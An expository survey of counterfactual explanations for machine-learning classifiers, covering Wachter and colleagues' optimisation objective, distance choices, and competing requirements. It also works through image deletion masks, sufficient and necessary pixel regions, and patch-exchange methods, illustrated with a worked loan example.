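# Counterfactual explanations of classifiers: deletion masks, image patches, prototypes, constrained adversarial examples and entropy-based feature selection

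## What a counterfactual explanation of a classifier is

A counterfactual explanation describes how an input would have to differ for a classifier to put it in another class. The usual example is a loan applicant who was refused with an income of £30,000 but would have been accepted with £45,000. Such explanations belong to explainable AI, the branch of machine learning concerned with making the outputs of complicated models understandable. Unlike much of that field, they describe only how a model's output depends on its input, not how the model works internally.

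Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, gave the idea its standard mathematical form. They were writing about European data protection law, and counterfactuals appealed partly for practical reasons. A bank can use one to explain a decision without revealing its scoring rule, which it would rather keep secret, and an applicant can understand it without following the millions of parameters a deep network may have. Wachter and colleagues cite a forerunner by Martens and Provost, whose method deleted words from a web page until a classifier stopped labelling the page as adult content.

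Researchers use the word "counterfactual" loosely. *A Novel Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithm for Counterfactual Generation* (2025) distinguishes the counterfactual, which is the altered data point, from the explanation, which is the plain-language statement of how that point differs from the original.

### A classifier and a loan

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns one of a fixed set of classes. The input is a list of numbers called features, such as an applicant's income and age or the brightness of every pixel in a photograph. Most classifiers compute a score for each class, often a probability, and return the class with the highest score. With only two classes, a classifier can instead compute a single score and compare it with a threshold.

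Take an invented bank that looks at two features: income, a, in units of £20,000, and years in the current job, b. Its score is

z = 2a + b − 5

and it grants a loan when z is at least 0. An applicant with a = 1 and b = 1, written (1, 1), scores −2, so the bank refuses her. (If the bank wants a probability, the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns −2 into about 0.12 and 0 into exactly 0.5.) The inputs at which a classifier switches from one class to another form its decision boundary, which for this bank is the straight line 2a + b = 5.

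The gradient of the score is a list of how fast the score rises with each feature. Here it is (2, 1), because each unit of income adds 2 to the score and each year in the job adds 1. The rule is linear, so the gradient is the same for every applicant. A neural network's gradient varies from input to input, and software computes it with the same differentiation routine it uses in training. Many searches for counterfactuals follow the gradient because it points in the direction in which the score rises fastest.

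### "Why this class rather than that one?"

*Contrastive Explanation* (Miller, 2018) argues that when people ask why P happened, they mean why P rather than Q, where Q is what they expected, though they often leave Q unspoken. The paper draws on an earlier survey of more than 250 papers in philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. It argues that people seldom want a complete explanation, which for the refused applicant might include every record the bank used to train its model, every weight in the model and her employer's pay policy.

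The choice of Q changes the answer. Miller retells the philosopher Garfinkel's example of Willie Sutton, a bank robber who supposedly told a journalist that he robbed banks because that was where the money was. This explains why he robbed banks rather than other places, but not why he robbed at all.

Another philosopher, Lipton, proposed the Difference Condition, which says that a good answer must name something that helped to cause P and had no counterpart in the events that led to Q not happening. The explanation leaves out whatever the two histories share. When a barn burns down because someone dropped a cigarette in the hay, people cite the cigarette and not the oxygen, which was just as necessary but is also present in barns that don't burn. Miller applies this to a classifier that has labelled a picture as a crow. Someone who wonders why the label was not "magpie" needs to hear about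 the magpie's white colouring, because magpies also have the beak, feathers and wings that count towards "crow".

Temple argued that the contrastive question "why P rather than Q?" is just the ordinary question "why P and not Q?" in different words. Lipton replied that a full answer to the ordinary question would have to explain completely both why P happened and why Q did not, which is far more than the person asking wanted. This matters in practice for classifiers, because a complete explanation of one output of a deep network involves all its parameters, while the difference between two inputs may be a single number.

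The target class is the class that the altered input is meant to receive. If a classifier has only two classes, such as "refused" and "granted", the target is always the one the original input did not receive. If it has more, someone has to choose the target or let the algorithm take whichever other class is easiest to reach.

### Closeness to the output, distance from the input

Training a classifier means holding the data fixed and adjusting the weights. Wachter and colleagues turn this round, holding the weights fixed and adjusting the input. For an original input x and a desired score y′, they look for the altered input x′ that solves

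min over x′, max over λ:  λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term is the squared gap between the score of x′ and the desired score. The second is the distance between x′ and x. The number λ sets the weight of the first term relative to the second. In practice, the program solves for x′, then raises λ and solves again until the score is close enough to the desired one. For the loan, with a desired score of 0 and squared straight-line distance, λ = 1 gives an x′ of roughly (1.67, 1.33), which scores −0.33, so the loan is still refused. At λ = 10 the score is −0.04, and it approaches 0 as λ grows.

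The squared term penalises overshooting as much as undershooting, so the solutions lie close to the decision boundary. Moore, Hammerla and Watkins describe the same result for their own gradient search in *Explaining Deep Learning Models with Constrained Adversarial Examples* (2019). When the boundary is curved, the search can also get stuck in a local optimum. Wachter and colleagues therefore start it from several random points and keep the best result, and they suggest offering the others as alternative explanations.

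The choice of counterfactual then depends on d. The L2, or Euclidean, distance is the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each feature. The nearest grant to (1, 1) by L2 is (1.8, 1.4), at a distance of 2/√5, or 0.894, in the direction of the gradient. The L1, or Manhattan, distance is the sum of the absolute changes, so a unit change counts the same in every feature. Since income raises the score twice as fast as years do, the nearest grant by L1 changes income alone, to (2, 1), at distance 1. L2 favours several small changes over one large one because squaring gives large changes more weight, while L1 tends to leave most features unchanged.

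The units of each feature matter as much as the distance formula. Wachter and colleagues recommend L1 distance with each feature's change divided by its median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of that feature's values from their own median. A change in a feature that varies a lot between people then adds less to the total distance. If the deviation were 1 for income and 3 for years, two extra years would add 2/3 and a unit of income would add 1. The nearest point at which the application is granted would move to (1, 3), so the applicant's closest alternative depends on the scaling that someone at the bank chose.

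Wachter and colleagues show that a poor choice of distance measure can produce impossible counterfactuals. They trained a small network, with two hidden layers of 20 neurons, to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade-point average and entrance-exam score. They then searched for the changes that would give each of five students an average prediction. With plain squared L2 distance, the search gave race, coded as 0 for white and 1 for black, fractional and negative values. When they forced race to be 0 or 1, one student's grade-point average came out at −1.6 and another's at 8.4, on a scale that normally runs from 0 to 4. The weighted L1 distance left all five students' grade-point averages unchanged and altered their exam scores and, for the two black students, their race, which showed that the model depended on race. But Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual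 that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race played no part, because it describes only some of the ways in which the decision depends on the input.

### Four requirements that pull apart

A counterfactual is *valid* if the classifier assigns the altered input to the target class. *Fair Recourse for All* (2026) measures validity over a whole dataset as the share of people who get a valid counterfactual.

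A counterfactual explanation is *sparse* if it changes few features. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) measures sparsity by counting the changed features, so, confusingly, a low sparsity score means a sparse explanation.

*Plausibility* is how closely the altered input resembles real data. An altered input can be close to the original and still be implausible. Keane, Kenny and colleagues (2021), in *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations*, give the example of a house with 2.312 rooms, which is very close to a house with two rooms but makes no sense. Resemblance to data of the target class is a stricter test. Van Looveren and Klaise (2019), in *Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations Guided by Prototypes*, imagine a model that values a house below £500,000, but above it if only the number of bedrooms increases. The altered house is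 not far from houses in general, but with its old floor area it looks little like houses that sell for more than £500,000.

*Actionability* is whether the person concerned could make the change. *Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) distinguishes it from plausibility, which is whether the change is believable. For example, a counterfactual that gives a 40-year-old applicant an age of 25 is plausible but not actionable, because the applicant can't become younger.

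The loan shows how these requirements collide.

| Altered applicant (a, b) | Score z | L2 distance | L1 distance | Features changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1) | −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| (1.8, 1.4) | 0 | 0.894 | 1.2 | 2 |
| (2, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 3) | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| (2.5, 3) | 3 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 2 |

The first row is the closest but is invalid. Suppose that most of the bank's successful borrowers are near (2.5, 3), since pay and length of service tend to rise together. Then (2, 1) is sparse but unusual, and the plausible alternative is two and a half times as far away and changes both features. If the applicant's employer will not raise her pay, she can reach only (1, 3), by waiting two years.

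Verma, Dickerson and Hines (2020), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning*, write the requirements as additions to Wachter and colleagues' objective:

min over x′ in A, max over λ:  λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′) + g(x′ − x) + l(x′; X)

Here A restricts the search to changes the person could make, g penalises changing many features, and l penalises straying from the training data X. In a sum like this, giving one term more weight generally worsens the results on the others. In *CEL*, Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues (2026) found this trade-off when they ran 14 methods on 18 datasets: no method was best on every measure. Among methods that explain single inputs, the one by Moore and colleagues gave the closest counterfactuals and a method called DiCE changed the fewest features, but the counterfactuals from both tended to fall where real data are sparser.

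A counterfactual can be valid in a weak or a strong sense. An income of 2 gets this applicant her loan if everything else stays the same, but a person with an income of 2 and no time in the job scores −1. Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, call this weak validity. Strong validity requires the change to work whatever values the other features take, as an income of 2.5 does here. They prove that, for features with finitely many values, no method can always return an answer that is strongly valid and uses only new values. For example, a classifier might return 1 when exactly one of two switches is on. If both start off, flipping the first switch changes the class only while the second stays off, and flipping both leaves the class unchanged. By their analysis, nearly all existing methods provide only weak validity, so a counterfactual normally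 applies to one person and does not give a rule for others.

### Saliency maps and causes

A saliency map marks the parts of an image that matter most to a class score, and the simplest version plots the size of the gradient at each pixel. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, object that for a linear classifier this method gives the same map for every image, so it cannot show what mattered in a particular image. The bank's classifier, for example, has the gradient (2, 1) for both accepted and refused applicants.

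Methods that weight each feature's contribution to a single decision avoid that objection but still propose no change. Moore and colleagues imagine a customer who learns that her salary and age counted against her, but not how much more she would need to earn or whether waiting until she is older would be enough. She could work this out from the gradient and her score if the classifier were linear, but not if it were a neural network, because the gradient would then change as her features change.

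A counterfactual also describes only the classifier, not cause and effect in the world outside it. Wachter and colleagues state that their counterfactuals describe what a system treats as true, which need not match reality. If a lender considered Capricorns more trustworthy, "with a birthday in January you would have got the loan" could be a correct explanation of its decision.

Counterfactuals can mislead people who take them as advice, because changing one feature may change others. Suppose the applicant reads (2, 1) and doubles her pay by changing employers. Her years in the job fall to zero, so her features become (2, 0), and the bank refuses her again with a score of −1. A counterfactual can also overstate the change needed. Karimi and colleagues describe a bank that lends when salary plus five times savings reaches $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and savings of $25,000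 would need a salary of $100,000 if her savings stayed the same. But if people save 30% of what they earn, a salary of $85,000 is enough, because it adds $3,000 to her savings. They prove that, in general, changing just the features named in a counterfactual is guaranteed to reproduce it only when those features don't affect the others.

Wachter and colleagues anticipated this objection. They answered that accurate causal models are hard to build and harder to convey to lay people, and that a person can use a counterfactual to check the data behind a decision for mistakes without a causal model. That is a fair defence of using counterfactuals to understand or contest a decision, but a weak defence of using them as instructions. Beretta (2026), in *Towards Realistic Models of Change*, argues that instructions must also account for how long each action takes to have its effect. *Towards Non-Adversarial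 Algorithmic Recourse* (2024) cites a proposal by König and colleagues to aim at the true outcome, such as being able to repay, instead of the classifier's prediction of it.

### Five added requirements

Five methods published between 2017 and 2020 all look for a change to the input that alters the classifier's output, but each adds its own requirement. Fong and Vedaldi want the change to be small, so they search for the fewest pixels whose deletion sharply lowers a class score. Akula and colleagues (2020) want it to be recognisable, so they add or remove visual properties such as stripes instead of single pixels. Van Looveren and Klaise want it to be realistic, so they pull the altered input towards a class prototype, a point that represents typical members of another class. Moore and colleagues start with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered, often imperceptibly, so that a classifier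 gets them wrong, and they restrict which changes are allowed. For example, an age may rise but never fall. Le and colleagues (2020) limit the change to a few features and use entropy, a measure of uncertainty, to avoid choosing two that carry the same information.

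## Deleting the fewest pixels that lower a class score

Fong and Vedaldi treat an explanation as a testable prediction about a classifier. If a classifier returns +1 for images of robins and −1 for everything else, one explanation is the rule "It returns +1 exactly when the image shows a robin." The share of images for which the rule fails measures how unfaithful it is. Another possible rule is that the classifier gives the same answer for an image and a rotated copy of it. A rule that holds for rotations of up to 30 degrees is more informative than one for up to 10 degrees because it implies the 10-degree rule, so a search should look for the largest angle at which the rule still holds.

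A local explanation is a rule about how a classifier responds to variations of a single image. The gradient gives such a rule for every small change in the pixels, but most of these changes mean nothing to a person. Fong and Vedaldi argue that an explanation is only as meaningful as the changes it describes, so they consider only deletions of part of the image. Their explanations have the form "without this region, the classifier no longer recognises the robin", which anyone can check by editing the image and running the classifier again.

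### The mask and what replaces the pixels

A deletion mask m gives each pixel u a value m(u) between 0 and 1, where 1 keeps the pixel and 0 removes its information. A classifier needs a value for every pixel, so something has to fill the hole. Fong and Vedaldi try three fillings: a constant colour (the average), random noise, and a blurred copy of the image. For the first two, the new pixel is a mixture,

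m(u) · x₀(u) + (1 − m(u)) · filling,

where x₀ is the original image. For the third, the program replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings, and the mask controls how wide those surroundings are. At its widest the blur has a standard deviation of 10 pixels, enough to make a photograph 224 pixels across hard to recognise. Later methods fill the hole with generated content.

The blur formula in the paper is printed backwards. It sets the width of the blur to σ₀ · m(u), with σ₀ = 10, so a pixel with m(u) = 1 gets the most blur and a pixel with m(u) = 0 gets none. The other two formulas do the reverse, keeping a pixel where m(u) = 1 and deleting it where m(u) = 0. The printed formula would also make the search pointless, because a mask of all ones would blur the entire image but count as deleting nothing. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth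 Masks* (Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi, 2019) gives the correct width, σ_max · (1 − m(u)).

### The price of a deletion

Call the class whose score the mask should lower the explained class, c. If Φ(x₀; m) is the image after deletion and f_c is the score of class c, the best mask minimises

λ‖1 − m‖₁ + f_c(Φ(x₀; m))

The first term adds up how much of the image the mask deletes, and the second is the class score after the deletion. λ is the penalty for deleting one pixel.

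This invented example uses regions instead of pixels to show the effect of penalizing deletion. A classifier gives an image a score of 0.90. Deleting region A lowers the score to 0.30, deleting region B lowers it only to 0.70, and deleting both lowers it to 0.05.

| Deleted | Score left | Total at 0.1 per region | Total at 0.3 | Total at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | **0.90** |
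| A | 0.30 | 0.40 | **0.60** | 1.00 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.40 |
| A and B | 0.05 | **0.25** | 0.65 | 1.45 |

When the penalty λ is 0.1, the best choice is to delete both A and B. At 0.3 it is to delete only A, and at 0.7 it is to delete nothing. Once A is gone, deleting B lowers the score by another 0.25, so B is worth deleting only when λ is below 0.25. Which region counts as the smallest that matters therefore depends partly on the choice of λ. Fong and Vedaldi use 0.0001 for most of their pictures and 0.001 in their tests of how well the masks locate objects.

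They also describe a mirror-image problem, which they call the preservation game. It looks for the least that someone could keep while the score stays high, and it minimises

λ‖m‖₁ − f_c(Φ(x₀; m))

In practice, deletion gave Fong and Vedaldi better-looking maps. In the paper's supplementary materials, they suggest that an image always contains some evidence for the class that a mask can remove. If the score is already low, though, a mask can hardly raise it without introducing something that was not in the image.

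A mask has hundreds of values, too many to try every combination as in the table, so the search uses gradient descent to reduce the total over 300 small steps. It starts with a mask that blurs a disc in the centre of the image. The disc is the smallest one that produces 99% of the drop in score caused by blurring the whole image.

### Masks that fool the network

A search for a deletion mask can easily lower its objective with faint patterns like those in adversarial examples. Fong and Vedaldi found that their plain objective produced such patterns. In one image, the mask had swirls along the rim of a cup. In another, it left a pole intact and put sharp marks in the sky. The problem was worse when they replaced pixels with a constant colour or noise than when they blurred them, because both replacements can create hard edges.

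Such a mask does describe something true about the network, and whether it counts as an explanation is a separate question. Fong and Vedaldi wanted to know how the network behaves on ordinary images, so they made these patterns harder to draw in three ways. They learn a mask of only 28 × 28 values, then enlarge it eightfold and blur it, so that it has no fine detail. They add a total-variation penalty, which charges for differences between neighbouring mask values and so favours smooth blobs. And they shift the image by up to three pixels at random at each step, so that a mask has to work on average and not just in one exact position. The full objective is

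λ₁‖1 − m‖₁ + λ₂ Σ_u ‖∇m(u)‖^β + E_τ[ f_c(Φ(x₀(· − τ); M)) ]

where M is the enlarged mask, ∇m(u) is the change in the mask around pixel u, and E_τ is the average over random shifts τ.

To test the remedies, they simplified the masks for 5,000 images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They blurred each mask further, converted it to an on-or-off shape, and applied the shape with all three fillings. Scores fell quickly with each filling, although the search had used only blur. A pattern that depended on exact pixel values would probably have stopped lowering the score after these changes, so the result is decent evidence that most masks covered something the network uses.

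### What the masks found

In the most direct test, Fong and Vedaldi turned the maps from several saliency methods into boxes, blurred each box, and looked for the smallest one that removed 80%, 90%, 95% or 99% of the score. Their masks gave the smallest boxes on average at all four levels. The comparison favoured their masks, which were the only maps optimised to lower this network's score by blurring. The result therefore shows that the optimiser works, but not that the other methods misdescribe the network.

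The test on animals is more informative because it measures an impression, that some masks seemed to cover faces more than feet. Fong and Vedaldi took 3,558 images from 76 classes of animals, with the positions of eyes and feet already marked, and averaged the mask in a 5 × 5 window around each mark. In all 76 classes, the mask deleted more around the eyes than around the feet. The supplement gives the average mask value at the feet divided by the value at the eyes, so a higher ratio means relatively more deletion at the eyes. The ratio was 4.03 for small mammals and 1.96 for amphibians and reptiles. It also varied a lot between species, with 3.82 for tigers and 1.07 for bison.

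Two images show how to check a mask by hand. In a picture that the network labelled "chocolate sauce", the mask covered a spoon and not the jar of sauce. Blurring the spoon by hand lowered the score more than blurring the jar. Fong and Vedaldi looked through some of the ImageNet pictures for that class and thought they contained more spoons than jars, which would explain the result, but they report no count. In a picture of a truck, a rival method, contrastive excitation backprop, which traces a class score back through the layers of the network, highlighted the rear bumper. Blurring the bumper raised the truck score from 0.717 to 0.850, while blurring a box based on the mask lowered it sharply. The best argument for defining saliency by deletion is that tests like these can then show that a map is wrong, which is impossible for a heat map with no stated meaning.

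A mask can also explain the score of a class that the network did not predict. The network correctly classified only 8% of the "sunglasses" images in one ImageNet test set, yet the masks for that class fell on the glasses in most of them. It had apparently learned to detect sunglasses reasonably well but gave other labels higher scores.

The masks also helped detect adversarial examples. Masks for adversarial images differed enough from those for clean ones that a second classifier, given only the masks, told the two apart with 93.6% accuracy. Deleting the masked region from an adversarial image restored the network's original label in 40.64% of 5,000 cases.

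The masks did less well at locating objects. In a test on about 50,000 ImageNet images, each method had to produce a box that sufficiently overlapped one drawn by a person. The masks failed on 43.1% to 44.0% of images, depending on how the map was turned into a box, while the best competing method failed on 38.7%. In the "pointing game", a method scores a hit when the strongest point on its map lies on an object of the right class. On about 20,000 images from COCO, which has many cluttered scenes, the masks scored 37.49% and contrastive excitation backprop scored 50.95%. Always pointing at the centre of the image scored 27.93%.

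Fong and Vedaldi had expected this, because a method that looks for the smallest decisive evidence need not cover the object. A mask on the spoon counts as a miss in the pointing game even though it describes the network correctly. I don't think that excuses everything, since sliding a soft blurred disc across the image and recording the drop in score reached 45.41%. Fong and Vedaldi concede that the idea may be sounder than their implementation, and noticed that the smoothing penalties left very small objects without a usable mask.

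### Is a deletion a counterfactual?

A deletion mask supports a counterfactual statement about a score, such as "if this region had been blurred, the truck score would have been lower." A counterfactual in the strict sense also needs a change of class, but the objective contains the score of only one class and doesn't require such a change. A score that falls from 0.90 to 0.30 can still be the highest if the remaining 0.70 is spread thinly over 999 other classes. In Miller's terms, the mask explains why the classifier chose truck rather than not truck, but not why it chose truck rather than bus, which is the more useful question.

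If the label does change, the new one depends on what remains in the picture. Kelly and Chockler (2025) studied these new labels in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*. When they removed the pixels a classifier needed for "ladybug", it returned "leaf beetle". A colobus monkey without its muzzle became a guenon, another monkey. These changes could be read as answers to a contrastive question, because they show what separates two similar classes. But other changes were between less similar classes. A washbasin became a toilet seat, and an image that the classifier had wrongly labelled "ox" became a moped.

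Deletion can also only remove content from an image, so it explains little when a label depends on something being absent. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (Kelly, Yaacov et al., 2026) gives the example of a brain scan that a classifier has labelled free of tumours. A doctor who wants to know what the classifier would have accepted as a tumour needs an image with something added. A deletion mask is a valid counterfactual only when it changes the label, and even then nobody has chosen the target class. It is better understood as a test of what the current score depends on.

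### When either of two regions is enough

Suppose a picture shows two seals, and either would be enough for the label "seal". The score for that label is 0.90. Deleting one seal lowers it to 0.88, and deleting both lowers it to 0.05. Someone who deletes one region at a time will conclude that neither seal matters.

Philosophers call this overdetermination. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) uses the standard example, in which Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle at the same moment. The bottle would still have broken if only one of them had thrown, so by a simple counterfactual test, neither throw caused it to break. The paper is about the internal parts of neural networks, but its remedy of intervening on sets of causes, as well as on single ones, also applies to images.

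Fong and Vedaldi's objective does evaluate regions jointly. With a penalty of 0.1 per deleted region, the objective is 0.90 with nothing deleted, 0.98 with one seal deleted and 0.25 with both deleted, so the best mask covers both. Gradient descent can struggle to find that mask because it takes small steps, and the first steps from an intact image barely lower the class score. Starting from a large blurred disc helps if the disc covers both seals. Duplicate evidence is also easier to miss because deleting both seals lowers the objective only when the penalty is below 0.425 per region, whereas deleting a single seal with the same effect would lower it at any penalty up to 0.85.

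A deletion mask that covers both seals doesn't show that either was enough for the classifier unless it is compared with the preservation mask. If either region is enough, deletion has to remove both and preservation keeps one. If the classifier needs both, deletion removes one and preservation keeps both. Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, show the first case in a picture of seals. They used Fong and Vedaldi's procedure to find what they call the smallest destroying region and the smallest sufficient region. The sufficient region was a small patch with part of one seal's face and whiskers. A person would struggle to recognise it, but the classifier was over 90% confident. The destroying region was much larger, and deleting it removed all the evidence of seals.

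Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020), in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, divided each of 50,000 ImageNet images into a 7 × 7 grid and searched for minimal sets of patches that kept at least 90% of the classifier's original confidence when everything else was blurred or blacked out. For about 80% of the images, ten patches or fewer were enough, roughly a fifth of the picture. With their widest search, 18% of images had two or more such sets with no patch in common, and about 31% did when the sets could share one patch. They also report an average of 1.87 separate sets per image and a most common value of 2, which I can't reconcile with their finding that 79% of images had exactly one. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) reports that about 30% of 5,000 images had multiple sets when one shared patch was allowed, which is close to the 2020 result.

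These counts depend on how much confidence a region has to keep. *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers* (2023) reran the search by Shitole and colleagues with a threshold of 0.1. The search returned many more regions, but the original class was still the classifier's first choice in only 20% of them.

They also depend on the network. *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods* (Jiang, Khorram and Li, 2022) distinguishes "disjunctive" networks, which can reach a confident answer from any of several small sets of patches, from "compositional" ones, which combine many patches and lose confidence gradually as patches are removed. LeViT-256, which was trained partly to imitate an older kind of network, had 12.59 minimal sets per image with 5.50 patches each, while Swin-T, which was not, had 8.90 sets with 8.01 patches each.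 Jiang, Khorram and Li then removed patches from these sets one at a time and counted the subsets that kept at least half of the original confidence. Swin-T had 7,268 per image and LeViT-256 had 254. Deleting a single region should therefore mislead most often for disjunctive networks, because in a compositional network each patch usually contributes something and deleting it lowers the score.

### A network that draws the masks

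Dabkowski and Gal wanted one region that was both sufficient and destroying, so they put both requirements into a single objective:

λ₁ TV(M) + λ₂ AV(M) − log f_c(Φ(X, M)) + λ₃ f_c(Φ(X, 1 − M))^λ₄

TV(M) is the total variation of the mask M, and AV(M) is its average value, which is included to keep the mask small. The third term rewards a high score when only the masked region of the image X remains, and the fourth penalises a high score when that region is removed.

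They also worried that the filling could add misleading evidence. Painting part of a picture green, for example, may lead the classifier to detect grass and become more confident that the picture shows a giraffe. They therefore randomly used blur half the time and a random colour with noise the other half, so that no mask could depend on the effect of one filling.

Their larger change was to train a second network that takes an image and a class name and produces the mask in one pass, which replaced the separate search for each image. They trained it on 250,000 images, and it processes more than 100 images a second. At first it always masked the most prominent object, whatever the class name. They fixed this by giving it the name of a wrong class 30% of the time and rewarding an empty mask in those cases. On the ImageNet localisation test, its boxes failed on 36.9% of images, compared with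 43.1% for Fong and Vedaldi's masks and 46.3% for a box in the middle of the picture.

Dabkowski and Gal argue that a search on a single image overfits, producing masks that suit the image and not the classifier's general behaviour, and that a network that has to handle many images is less able to exploit artifacts. That is plausible, but the masking network also learns patterns from its training data, and they admit that it may be biased. The sharp outlines of its masks might reflect what the classifier uses or only where objects usually end. A better localisation score can't show which, because a mask that finds the object scores well in either case.

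### Fixing the area in advance

Fong and colleagues returned to searching image by image and removed the price λ. Their complaint was that a class score, an area and a measure of smoothness have no common unit, so nobody can say what a particular balance between them means. Instead, they fix the area of the mask as a fraction a of the image and find the mask m_a of that area that keeps the score highest. They then look for the smallest area at which the score reaches a chosen level Φ₀:

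a* = min { a : f_c(Φ(x₀; m_a)) ≥ Φ₀ }

To hold the area fixed, the program sorts the mask values, compares them with a list that has the right number of zeros followed by the right number of ones, and penalizes any difference very heavily. It also builds every mask from smooth bumps, so smoothness no longer needs a weight either.

In the earlier example with regions A and B, this is like finding the fewest regions whose deletion brings the score below a chosen value. For 0.35 the answer is A, and for 0.10 it is A and B. The answer still depends on a choice, but the choice is now a score, which people can understand and compare across images. Fong and colleagues set Φ₀ to the intact image's score. For a picture of a porcupine, keeping about 15% of the image gave a higher score than keeping all of it.

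The new masks did much better in the pointing game. On a standard set of 4,952 photographs, they scored 88.0% with one network, the highest of the methods compared. With another network they scored 88.9%, behind contrastive excitation backprop at 90.7%. On COCO they came second with the first network. As a basic check, Fong and colleagues also scrambled the classifier's weights, because a map that stays the same after scrambling cannot depend on what the classifier has learned. The masks changed markedly.

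*Extremal Contours* (Karimzadeh, Alonso and colleagues, 2025) restricts the mask's shape even further, to the inside of a single smooth closed curve around a movable centre. The curve takes a few numbers to describe, instead of one per pixel, and can't form the fine patterns that fool a network. On 100 COCO images with a standard network, 60% of the mask's weight fell on the annotated objects, compared with 51% for the masks of Fong and colleagues. On 100 ImageNet images with the same network, the older masks did better, by 81% to 78%, and also scored higher on a test of faithfulness. The curves tend to be rounded and fit long objects badly. The search also preserves or destroys the network's internal summary of the image, not the score of a named class, so the curves explain something slightly different.

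### Minimal sufficient and necessary regions

In recent work, Kelly and Chockler define these regions exactly before trying to compute them. They call a set of pixels sufficient if the classifier still returns the original class when given only those pixels, necessary if masking them changes the class, and complete if it is both. None of these sets may contain a superfluous pixel. They prove that deciding whether a set of pixels meets any of these definitions is co-NP-complete, so in practice programs have to approximate.

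*Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (2024) describes a program called ReX. ReX divides the image into four parts, tries every combination of masked and visible parts, and subdivides the combinations that keep the original class. It repeats this from different random divisions, ranks pixels by how often they appear in successful combinations, and adds them in that order until the classifier outputs the original class again. It uses no gradients, so it works on classifiers whose internals are hidden.

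On average, ReX needed only about 4% of the image for a sufficient set, compared with the fifth that Shitole and colleagues found. Much of the gap probably arises because Shitole and colleagues required 90% of the original confidence, while ReX only requires the original class to rank first. For the washbasin, confidence fell from 0.60 on the whole image to 0.04 on the sufficient set. To restore the original confidence exactly, ReX needed about 53% of the image on average. *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (2025) adds that practically every masked image ReX tests is unlike anything in the classifier's training data. A region that is sufficient against a black background may be sufficient partly because of that background.

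Adding pixels to a region that is sufficient for a class can change the classifier's answer. Kelly and Chockler took a region sufficient for "ladybug", added at most 20 more pixels from the same picture, and the answer became "newt". Fong and colleagues found that scores rose steadily with the area of the mask for 98.45% of ImageNet images, but they compared the best mask of each size, while Kelly and Chockler added particular pixels to a particular region. The two results are compatible, and together they suggest that scores rise with area for the best regions but may not for arbitrary ones. If adding pixels to a sufficient region never changed the answer, every sufficient region would have to share at least one pixel with every necessary one. Since it can change the answer, a sufficient region and a necessary region may have no pixels in common.

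*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) makes the choice between the two adjustable. It measures how far a set S of features is from being sufficient, Δ_suf, and how far it is from being necessary, Δ_nec, and minimises

α · Δ_suf(S) + (1 − α) · Δ_nec(S)

over sets of limited size. If the minimum is ε, then S misses sufficiency by at most ε/α and necessity by at most ε/(1 − α). "Necessary" has a stronger meaning in this scheme than in Kelly and Chockler's. Without S, the model's output has to fall back to its average over reference inputs, so turning a ladybug into a leaf beetle might not be enough.

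*A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same search to language models that answer questions about images. The method samples many masks of exactly k regions, keeps the best and samples again near those, because ranking regions one by one can miss evidence that matters only in combination.

Kelly and colleagues use sufficient and complete sets to build an image that receives a chosen class, which deletion alone cannot do. For a scan labelled healthy, their program finds the most similar scan labelled diseased and looks up the pixels that were sufficient for that label. It then marks a small rectangle in the healthy scan and moves the pixel values inside it, step by step, towards the values in that set. If the label doesn't change, it tries a larger rectangle. They tested this on 560 brain scans and 277 photographs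 of skin that classifiers had labelled negative, and report that the edited images changed the predictions and stayed closer to the originals than images from generative models did. The edited images need not look like real disease, since someone auditing the classifier would want to know if a small, medically meaningless smudge is enough for the label "tumour".

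## Exchanging image patches and adding or removing visual concepts

A deletion mask has no target class and can only remove parts of an image. To explain why a classifier chose one species of bird rather than another, a method has to add something, such as part of a photograph of the other species. In *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019) look for the fewest regions of an image that would change the classifier's answer if they were replaced with regions from a second image. In one example, they explain why a classifier labelled a bird a crested auklet and not a red-faced cormorant. A saliency map might mark the auklet's crown, slender neck and coloured beak, but the two birds share many of these features, whereas exchanging regions picks out the beak.

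### The fewest exchanges

Call the original image I and the second image, which the classifier already assigns to the target class, I′. Goyal and colleagues cut the network in two. The first part, f, turns an image into a grid of cells, each with a list of numbers that describes one area of the picture. The second part, g, turns the grid into class scores. Their bird classifier has a 7 × 7 grid with 512 numbers per cell. The exchange takes place in this grid and not in the photographs:

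f(I*) = (1 − a) ∘ f(I) + a ∘ P f(I′)

The vector a contains a 1 for each cell to replace and a 0 for each cell to keep. P rearranges the cells of the second image, so any cell can go in any position, and ∘ multiplies cell by cell. The task is to find the a with the fewest 1s, and a matching P, for which g assigns the altered grid to the target class. If the number of replacements didn't matter, copying the entire second image would always work.

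A program can't try every combination of exchanges, because a 7 × 7 grid allows 49 × 49 = 2,401 single exchanges and about 2.8 million pairs. It therefore uses a greedy search, which tries all the single exchanges, keeps the one that raises the target class's score most, and repeats until the class changes.

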